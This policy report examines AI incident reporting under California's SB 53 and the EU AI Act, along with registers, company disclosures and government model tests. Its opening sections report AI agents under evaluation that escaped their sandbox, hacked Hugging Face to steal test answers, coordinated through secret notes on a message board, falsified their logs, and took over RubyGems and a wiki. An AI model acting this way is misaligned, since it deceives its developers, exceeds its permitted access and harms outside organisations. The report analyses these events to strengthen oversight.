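Supporters of early measures expect reports from companies to reach officials in time to be useful. The clearest test so far came in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's computer systems. California's SB 53 had been in force since January, but state officials said it did not require OpenAI to report the breach.

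### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it reduced their safeguards and ran them in an isolated environment. The models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, to steal the answers to the test. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article from the news site Mission Local, reports that about 1,200 agents (copies of the models working unsupervised) found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret notes. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents also falsified parts of their activity logs.

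Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help. When it announced the breach on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI also told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

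The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an outside investigation in late August. OpenAI limited it to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated or fixed the problem. They therefore couldn't establish what the company knew and when, which a regulator would especially want to know.

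At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

### SB 53's four categories

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The table compares each with the Hugging Face breach.

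| Category | When a developer must report it | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of, or tampering with, a frontier model's weights | It causes death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or damage exceeds $1 billion | No reported casualties, and no sign of damage on that scale |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | It causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody reported an injury |
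| Deception of the developer | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable, because agents falsified their logs |

The fourth category comes closest. It has an exception for evaluations, which KQED thinks covers OpenAI's test. But the statute exempts only deception in an evaluation designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, so a lawyer could argue that falsifying logs fell outside the exception.

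OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), where Winter and Bullock work, argues in a memo on SB 53 that no developer can make that judgement with confidence. It is also unclear whether the internal model mainly responsible was a "frontier model", because nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that its training used more than 10^26 operations. Snow's conclusion is defensible, but less certain than his answer suggests.

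California would have learned little from a report in any case. SB 53 requires a report to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. OpenAI had published most of that by 21 July. Mandatory reports are more useful when a company would not otherwise disclose an incident.

### Europe's "serious incident"

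OpenAI did report the breach to the European Union's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". In LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch explain why it was unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach.

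Under the Act, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems, meaning products built for a particular use, and did not adapt it when they later added rules for the models inside those systems. Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure under EU law, and there is no public evidence of death, injury or a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. That leaves harm to property, which here appears to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading, breaking into a company's servers wouldn't qualify.

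The Commission reads the definition more widely. Its guidelines include "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model, such as a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. Bastians and Herbosch infer that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI signed, also requires a report if a model's involvement led to such a breach, but neither the code nor the guidelines bind a court.

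It is also unclear whether the Act covered these models, since it mainly applies to models on the European market. OpenAI did not intend to release the model that did most of the damage. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, while the incident was under way. Bastians and Herbosch argue that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the reporting duty. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the duty because the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Bastians and Herbosch point out that the Act itself requires adversarial testing, so it would be odd if accidents during such tests didn't count. Their argument fits the purpose of reporting better, but a company that preferred not to report could rely on Küsters's.

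The European rules did better than California's here, partly because the Commission could broaden a poor definition through guidance. The AI Office had less power to follow up. Until 2 August it could only engage with companies informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October the office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews article, says the office had asked both companies for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The request to Anthropic concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

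### RubyGems and other missed incidents

OpenAI's agents had already caused trouble elsewhere in May 2026, when they flooded RubyGems, a public registry where programmers share code written in the Ruby language. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that Ruby Central, the registry's operator, closed it to new users for four days from 12 May and deleted over 500 malicious files.

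The public learned of OpenAI's role only in September, from independent researchers (BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026)). The researchers counted 2,000 packages and said that the agents had tried to steal credentials (Constantin's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (2026)). OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to gather public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

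According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident. Euractiv suggests that the company may interpret "serious incident" narrowly. If OpenAI believed the tasks were harmless, it may have thought there was nothing to report. SB 53 wouldn't have required a report, because the incident apparently injured nobody and so falls outside the same categories as the Hugging Face breach did.

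The RubyGems attack is a stronger argument for mandatory reporting than the Hugging Face attack. In both cases the victim noticed the attack but couldn't tell who was behind it, and only OpenAI had the records to connect the agents to its own tests. OpenAI disclosed its connection to the Hugging Face attack within days of Hugging Face's announcement, but the RubyGems attack stayed unexplained for four months. If OpenAI had recognised its agents in May and told a regulator, officials could have asked about its containment measures roughly two months before the attack on Hugging Face. However, a reporting duty that begins when a company discovers an incident does not help if the company fails to look for incidents.

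Two other incidents are harder to classify. In June OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government health portal, and Bastians and Herbosch write that OpenAI has not said whether it reported the breach to the AI Office. In the spring OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it as a message board. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts there and that OpenAI admitted it had not disclosed the episode publicly.

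News reports disagree about whether OpenAI told the AI Office about the wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a named Commission spokesperson who confirmed that a report had arrived but would not say when. Euractiv wrote later in September that OpenAI did not report the incident. A late report might partly explain the disagreement, but neither article establishes this.

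OpenAI therefore reported between one and three of these four incidents to the AI Office. In the earlier worked example, reporting first was better than immediate limits only if the chance of a timely response was above about 0.61. If officials learned of danger only from such reports, and each of the two later steps worked 85% of the time, the chance would be between 0.18 and 0.54, below that threshold. Four incidents at one company are far too few for a reliable estimate, and they exclude any that nobody has discovered. But OpenAI did report what seems to be the most serious of the four, and officials can also learn from victims, researchers and journalists.

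### How to repair the reporting rules

LawAI's memo attributes SB 53's poor performance to thresholds that are too high or too uncertain, reports that contain too little, and rules that let officials share them with too few people. A foreign government could steal a model's weights without triggering a report if the theft caused no injury (see the first section of the table).

The law doesn't authorise the Office of Emergency Services to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. Large developers' quarterly summaries provide some of the missing information, but they cover only the assessments a company chooses to make, so a company can reveal less by studying its risks less thoroughly. Officials may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure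 Law* (2025)), but they may not warn another developer whose models could fail in the same way.

LawAI's first proposed fix is to define incidents by observable events. Developers would have to report autonomous cyberattacks by a model, a model's escape from the developer's controls, unauthorised access to unreleased weights and damage to critical infrastructure, whether or not harm followed. They would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting such events, because a broad reporting duty would otherwise reward companies for not looking for them.

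The Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify. The RubyGems incident probably would too, even on OpenAI's account. OpenAI told the news agency AFP that its agents had used the registry to access the internet, which counts as escaping its controls if they weren't supposed to have access. Regulators wouldn't need to settle whether the agents had also tried to steal credentials.

Under the memo's proposal, the Office of Emergency Services could add categories by regulation, without waiting for a new law. Developers would also have to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, since more efficient training may soon produce very capable models with fewer than 10^26 operations. This requirement would remove the doubt about the internal model in the Hugging Face case.

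Developers would also report near misses, in which a dangerous failure happens to cause no harm, and anything else they consider important for public safety. LawAI argues that this catch-all creates little legal uncertainty because it depends on the company's own opinion. But that would also make it hard to enforce, since an agency would have to prove what the company believed. Bastians and Herbosch propose a narrower rule for Europe, covering near misses that indicate a material increase in systemic risk. Applying it would require the kind of judgement that LawAI criticises in SB 53.

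Once a report arrived, the office could compel records and testimony, order a developer to investigate particular questions, and examine the systems involved with outside experts. Companies would have to preserve evidence for five years. Large developers would send full quarterly risk reports instead of the current summaries. Officials could confidentially alert other developers exposed to the same weakness. These powers would address the most obvious gap in the public account of the Hugging Face breach, which is what OpenAI knew in May.

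Powers to question staff and inspect systems would also make the measure much heavier than one that only requires an office to receive forms, and opponents of early rules would see this as the expansion they predicted. Yet companies may not object to all of it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the breach. Governor Newsom has ordered officials to recommend a new definition of a critical safety incident.

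Broader categories would produce more reports. If a developer ran a million agent tests a month and an agent bypassed a control in one of every 10,000, the developer would have 100 incidents a month to report, most of them probably trivial. Detecting them would also be difficult. Küsters observes that researchers may be able to spot bad behaviour in a single record of a model's actions yet be unable to flag it across millions. The Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer lists the sorting of incident information among the early design choices that will shape California's system for years. Using a short standard form for minor events and reserving full investigations for a few could keep the work manageable.

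### What aviation does differently

Commercial aviation has collected reports of near misses for decades. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. California's rules leave a similar gap for AI developers.

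The United States set up its Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send it roughly 100,000 reports a year, and the total has passed two million. Most describe events in which nobody was hurt. With so many reports, analysts can notice that several crews have misread the same chart before the mistake causes a crash.

People report partly because the system protects them. NASA runs it for the aviation regulator, has no power to punish anyone, and removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can generally avoid a fine or a suspended licence, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

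NASA's analysts send alerts about urgent hazards to the regulator and others who can fix them, publish a monthly safety bulletin and maintain a database that anyone can search. Under SB 53, the public gets only an anonymised yearly summary. A developer relying on that summary might learn of another company's containment failure a year late.

AI regulators could copy aviation's protection from sanctions more easily than its anonymity. Bastians and Herbosch suggest a safe harbour that protects companies from sanctions for what they report, or a weaker version in which the AI Office treats companies that report everything as acting in good faith. Under the Code of Practice, reporting an incident already doesn't count as admitting wrongdoing. Anonymity is harder because aviation protects individuals, and there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, while only a handful of companies build frontier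 models. Readers could often guess which company an anonymised report described.

Immunity for a whole company could also do more harm than immunity for a pilot. If reporting an attack protected OpenAI from penalties, the company would have less reason to prevent the next one. A better arrangement might protect engineers who report near misses and stop regulators from using a company's report against it, but still let regulators punish careless conduct they can prove by other means. Even then, companies might stay quiet for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity.

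### What incident databases can show

Researchers also use public databases that collect AI incidents, mostly from news coverage, and the OECD runs one of the best known. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), dated 20 July, described the attack without identifying the developer. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated a day later, named OpenAI. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), dated 28 July, added four other platforms as victims.

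Together, the three entries are a useful record of how public knowledge developed over eight days, but counting them as separate incidents would count the same episode three times. AI software writes the summaries, and the OECD warns that they do not represent its official views.

Even with duplicates merged, the count would not measure how often AI causes harm. A rise in entries could reflect more accidents, more use of AI or more interest from journalists. These databases also miss incidents that stay secret. No one relying on news reports could have connected OpenAI to the RubyGems attack before September. When KQED wrote about the breach in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed containment failures, which may reflect their openness more than their safety. Meta has since disclosed an incident too.

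Aviation's database has the same weakness. Its reports are voluntary, so analysts can't use them to calculate how common a hazard is, but they do use them to discover problems. AI databases can also reveal problems and help officials decide which categories a mandatory system should include. To estimate rates, officials would also need to know how many tests companies run, for how long and with what safeguards.

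### What would settle the question

If California's first annual summary, due from January 2027, lists few or no incidents, it will be hard to interpret. Companies might have had no incidents that met SB 53's high thresholds, or they might have failed to report them. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The summary would be more useful if it listed the number of reports in each category, the delay between discovery and report, and any cases the office learned about from someone other than the developer.

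A better test would compare what companies reported with what investigators find in their internal records. California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, and the AI Office is still waiting for answers to its own requests. If the records show only the incidents already known, public disclosure and outside research have worked better than the law's narrow categories would suggest. Dozens of undisclosed escapes would mean officials have seen only a small and probably unrepresentative sample of incidents.

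The next escape that involves only unreleased models will also test Europe's reporting rules. OpenAI arguably had to report the Hugging Face breach only because GPT-5.6 Sol reached the market while the incident was under way. If no released model were involved, a company could more plausibly claim that it owed the AI Office no report.

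## What registers, company disclosures and government tests tell officials

Registers, company disclosures and government tests can inform officials earlier than incident reports, which arrive after something has gone wrong. With this earlier information, officials may still be able to influence how a company builds or releases a model.

Information is "decision-relevant" if it would change what an official does and arrives before the official has to choose. An accurate measurement of a model's hacking ability is not decision-relevant if it arrives a week after the model's release, although it may help with the next model. A prompt report is not decision-relevant either if officials would do the same thing whatever it contained.

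In the earlier worked example, doing nothing had an expected loss of 100p, where p is the probability that the danger is real, and binding limits had a loss of 10. An official with only those two choices should impose limits if p is above 0.1. If the official starts with an estimate of 0.2, a report that lowers it to 0.15 should not change the decision, but after one that lowers it to 0.04, the official should no longer impose limits. Few officials think in such exact terms, but anyone drafting a disclosure duty can ask what a company would have to report for the government to act differently.

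### What the 2023 US order produced

The United States briefly had something close to a national register of frontier models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a national security law from 1950, to make developers disclose how they trained, protected and tested their largest future models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. Three days later, the White House announced that it had compelled them to report "vital information", according to Fox News.

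The U.S. Department of Commerce had collected initial responses from major developers and computing providers by the time it proposed permanent rules in September 2024, according to *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* says that companies had disclosed their training plans, large computing clusters and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses.

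It is much less clear what officials did with the answers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the proposed permanent rule, lists the decisions that the information would support: whether to stimulate AI development, whether military suppliers could rely on a particular model, and whether the government should invest in protection against dangerous uses. It names no test result that would lead the government to delay or restrict a model.

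No public record seems to show that an official changed a decision because of these reports. That is only weak evidence that they were useless, because the law kept them confidential and President Trump cut the programme short by revoking the order.

The proposed rule did better on timing because officials could have learned of a model before it existed. Every quarter, companies would have notified the bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations that they planned for the next six months, then answered its questions within 30 days. These early notices would mostly have helped officials decide whom to question, since a model can't be tested before it exists. The more informative test results would have come later, perhaps shortly before release.

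The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold for models. It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. If Winter and Bullock were right that about five companies would have to report, each would spend about 1,000 hours a year, or about half of one employee's working year. This is much more work than sending an email every few months, to which they compared the reporting, but still little for a frontier developer.

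### Registers in Europe and China

The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then notify the Commission, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The developer has two weeks from when the model meets the threshold, or from when it becomes clear that it will, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

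According to a recital to the Act, reproduced in DATUREX (2024), notifications help the AI Office anticipate new models and contact developers early. The recital describes this as especially important for models planned for open-source release, because compliance may be harder to secure afterwards. An early notification could therefore inform officials' decisions even if it contained little more than a name and a planned release date.

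There seems to be no reliable public count of notifications. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, but a list of names wouldn't show whether companies had notified on time or what the AI Office did next. Companies have had to notify since August 2025, but the office has had enforcement powers for only a few months, so there has been little time for results.

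China's registers have a more direct effect. Since March 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has required companies to file details of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. Since August 2023, it has also required security assessments of public generative AI services that could have similar influence. In practice, the regulator can keep a service off the market by not accepting its filing, so this register works more like a licence.

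China's generative AI filings therefore help officials mainly to judge whether a service will produce content that the authorities prohibit. A chatbot could comply with the content rules and still be good at breaking into networks. The generative AI rules also exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, so a register like this would probably have missed the unreleased model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

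### How a computing threshold loses its meaning

The American and European registers use training compute to identify models worth watching because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable as developers find better algorithms, use better data or train new models on the outputs of stronger ones.

Suppose the computing needed to reach a given ability halves every h months. If it takes C operations today, then after t months it will take

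C × 2^(−t/h)

If the computation needed for an ability halves every h months, it falls tenfold in about 3.3h months. If h is 12, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today will need only 10^25 in about 40 months, and soon afterwards a developer could reach it without crossing even Europe's threshold. If h is 6, this takes about 20 months. These halving times are illustrative, but any steady improvement in efficiency eventually has the same effect.

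Companies are buying more computing power, so more models cross a fixed threshold, including some that are no longer remarkable. Officials could have a longer list that still omits some of the models they most need to know about. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the efficient models, but also many harmless ones.

The Commission is reviewing the 10^25 figure. It can also designate a model that nobody has reported to it as posing systemic risk, according to the text of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu. To do so, it has to learn about the model from someone else. The AI Office has opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build products on other companies' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These channels may help. The Commission could also use capability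 tests, which measure the danger more directly, but only after the model has been built.

### What companies choose to disclose

SB 53 gives California officials more detail about large developers than a register would. Anthropic, for example, has published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces risks from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A framework can help officials make decisions if it commits a company to a specific action when a model reaches a measurable level of ability. Officials would then know in advance what the company had promised and could prepare for cases where that seemed inadequate.

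Many frameworks are less precise than that. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from a group that campaigns for stricter controls on AI, recommended that Google DeepMind make the thresholds in its framework measurable. It also said it was unclear which body inside the company could halt a deployment independently of senior executives. An official reading the framework might learn which dangers the company was looking for, but not who could stop a release if it found one.

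Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions" when officials need proof that companies comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required annual third-party audits.

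These criticisms are fair, though they understate the value of a written commitment. After a leak or an accident, the attorney general can compare a company's conduct with its framework, which is easier than proving that the company broke a vague duty of care. But this is mostly useful for punishing companies, and gives officials little help in deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

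### Transparency scores

The most systematic scores for company disclosure are from December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in the previous edition. Researchers changed the questions and the set of companies, so the lower average does not prove that the same companies became more secretive.

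Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers 13 companies. Seven, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own transparency reports, and the index team prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they did to reduce those risks, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

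Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies that mainly sell to other businesses were much more open than those that also or only serve consumers. This may be because business customers demand documents that consumers don't ask for, but a comparison of 13 companies can't establish that. Five leading developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, scored in the middle. The researchers suggest large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to seek a high one.

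A high score doesn't mean that a model is safe, and many of the index's points have little to do with catastrophic risk. The index is more useful as a baseline for judging the new laws. If SB 53 is working, the large developers it covers should disclose more about risk than they did in 2025, and more than similar companies it doesn't cover.

No public audit seems to have scored companies on their compliance with SB 53 or the EU's Code of Practice. The closest equivalent from 2026 is the Future of Life Institute's index, which grades safety practices against its own criteria, so a company could comply with the law and still score badly.

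### How testing less makes a company look safer

Large developers send California summaries of internal-use risk, but these cover only the assessments a company chooses to make, so they can mislead officials.

Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and each independent test has a 30% chance of revealing it. A company that runs five tests will miss the ability about 17% of the time, while a company that runs only one will miss it 70% of the time and can then truthfully report that it found nothing.

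An official might begin with a 0.2 estimate that the ability exists. If the tests never raise false alarms, five clean results should lower that estimate to about 0.04, below the 0.1 at which limits become worthwhile in the earlier example. One clean result should lower it only to about 0.15, so the official should still favour limits. Officials could treat these two cases alike if a summary omits the number and quality of the tests.

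A company that looks harder for problems is also more likely to have to report bad news. SB 53 only partly counteracts this, because each large developer writes the framework it must follow. Officials could interpret the summaries more safely if the law required companies to list every assessment they ran, say how much effort went into each one, and use a minimum set of tests chosen by someone else.

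Officials also need someone who can interpret the results. The Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and others lists a writer who has since moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, so that office has at least begun to recruit people who know the field.

### The UK institute's tests

A government that runs its own tests doesn't have to rely on a company's account of how thoroughly it tested. Constantin reports that the UK institute spent five months building the Zero Energy network with the security firm SpecterOps. The table gives the results for three OpenAI models.

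| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would come to about $2,000 in computing, so most of the expense must be in building the network and paying skilled staff. The success rate rose from zero to 100% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so officials waiting for a few partial successes as a warning would have seen none. Now that models succeed every time, the success rate can't distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Time and cost still can, but the institute will soon need a harder test.

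Because the models' cyber safeguards were off, the results are relevant to what could happen if someone stole a model or bypassed its safeguards. They don't show how well the safeguards work, which an official would most need to know before deciding whether the public version was safe to release.

The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, a few days before OpenAI launched it, so the findings could have influenced the release, but there is no public evidence that they did. At launch, OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its own framework, and released it with safeguards. The institute's results supported that rating. Confirmation from a body that isn't selling the model is valuable, especially when a company has an interest in rating its products as less dangerous, but in this case it gave nobody an obvious reason to act differently.

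The public results changed official advice. On 1 December, the day the institute published them, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and repair known weaknesses within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The advice came about two weeks after the launch. Publishing the results before the launch might have given defenders that time, but it could also have given attackers ideas.

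In an earlier test by the AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute inferred that the advance was not confined to one family of models, which would have given a minister considering restrictions on Anthropic's model alone good reason to reconsider. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers only OpenAI's models, but the institute expects to test other companies' models.

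### What the US centre does

In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the UK institute's American counterpart, signed agreements that let it evaluate models before and after public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that CAISI had already completed dozens of evaluations, some on unreleased models.

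CAISI oversees a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, which brings together experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and other agencies. The tests focus on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. Staff with access to classified information may recognise dangers that a company's own testers would miss. But the government did not disclose what controls, if any, would follow from a bad result, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the results would affect officials' decisions.

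In June, President Trump signed an order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release (Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026)). The UK institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, so 30 days should be long enough for at least some useful tests. Scientific American reported that the order also asks companies to help choose "trusted partners" that would get early access to strengthen critical infrastructure. If a test result is worrying, defenders can then prepare even if nobody delays the release. Because the scheme is voluntary, a company that expects bad results could decline to take part.

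The order came less than two months after the UK institute reported on Claude Mythos Preview. Government tests may have contributed to the change in policy, but so might Anthropic's own findings or the publicity around the model. The timing alone isn't enough to tell which of them did.

The clearest case of CAISI changing a safeguard came in 2025, when it found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI showed that an attacker could use the flaws to take control of a session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The findings were easy to act on because they identified specific faults that OpenAI could repair without a new law.

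### Which sources have changed decisions

Government tests have the best record so far, although it is based on only a few cases. They led to a repair in the United States and new security advice in Britain, but none of these cases shows a test delaying or stopping a release.

Companies' own tests come second for officials, though they may have had larger effects inside the companies. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that preliminary tests could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in Astra, its then-unreleased model. It then strengthened the model's safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around them, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. That is a substantial improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times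 would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

Officials learned of these tests because OpenAI chose to publish them. A company with worse results, or one that had tested less, could have published less. Mandatory disclosure could narrow such differences in what companies disclose, but the public evidence doesn't yet show that California's confidential summaries have done so. The usefulness of incident reports is hard to judge because their record is so uneven, though a good one can reveal a failure that testers did not anticipate.

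The American and European registers rank last because no notification to either is publicly known to have changed an official's decision. They are still worth having if cheap, since a testing institute can't request access to a model it has never heard of. China's generative AI filings do affect which services reach the public, but they are a poor guide to what registration alone would achieve elsewhere.

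Governments could help show whether pre-release tests change what companies or officials do by publishing a short record of each test after the model is released. The record would list when officials received the results, when the company released the model and anything the company or government changed in between. If the company filed its planned safeguards and release date before testing began, it would be easier to tell which changes resulted from the test. If dozens of these records showed no changes, government tests would mostly be confirming what companies already knew.

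An inspector could compare the assessments a developer ran with those it summarised for California, and check whether developers ran fewer after the duty to summarise them took effect. The AI Office could report how long before release each notification arrived and how often notifications led to questions, a test or a change in the developer's plans.

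## Do early light rules protect the largest developers?

Reports and tests help officials, but they may also help the companies that supply them. Critics of early rules say that even light duties can cause entrenchment, strengthening established firms whether or not anyone intended it. Regulatory capture is a more serious charge. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. A clumsy rule can entrench large developers without capture. Companies can also capture a rule by weakening it, which may do nothing to keep competitors out.

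### How a light rule could favour large firms

Early light rules could protect the largest developers most simply through fixed compliance costs. Suppose that writing a safety framework, documenting assessments and paying lawyers costs $2 million a year, whatever the company's size. That is 10% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $20 million and 0.4% for one with $500 million. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg story that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $65 billion by August 2026, which would make its share about 0.003%. Some costs grow with the number of models a company releases, so the real gap would be narrower, but it would still be large.

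Large firms may also gain when legislators copy what those firms already do. Anthropic told California legislators that SB 53 would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A company that already publishes a safety framework spends little to comply, while a newcomer has to start from nothing. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that some large companies may want such rules because they force competitors up to their level. Anthropic's stated reason was that, without a law, developers would be tempted to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. Both explanations could be true of the same rule. Whether the public gains depends on how well the copied practices work, about which there is still little evidence.

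Access to officials is harder to measure. Dickinson points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise look for it elsewhere, and that the dominant technology companies supplying it have a stake in the outcome. Wei and colleagues cite one count in which industry employed 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, and another in which it accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held that year. "Industry" includes companies with opposing interests, so these figures don't show which companies got their way. Smaller firms sometimes have good access too. Two of the interviewees independently brought up Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the start-up Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company.

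Finally, customers may treat official attention as evidence of quality. A hospital choosing an AI supplier can't easily judge whether a model is safe, but it can see that one developer has published a framework and that a government laboratory has tested its models. A smaller developer might lose the contract because the law didn't apply to it. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2020) makes a related distinction for privacy law. Large firms have more resources for compliance, and business customers may separately prefer large vendors because they think the products are better.

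### From Stigler to "Little Tech"

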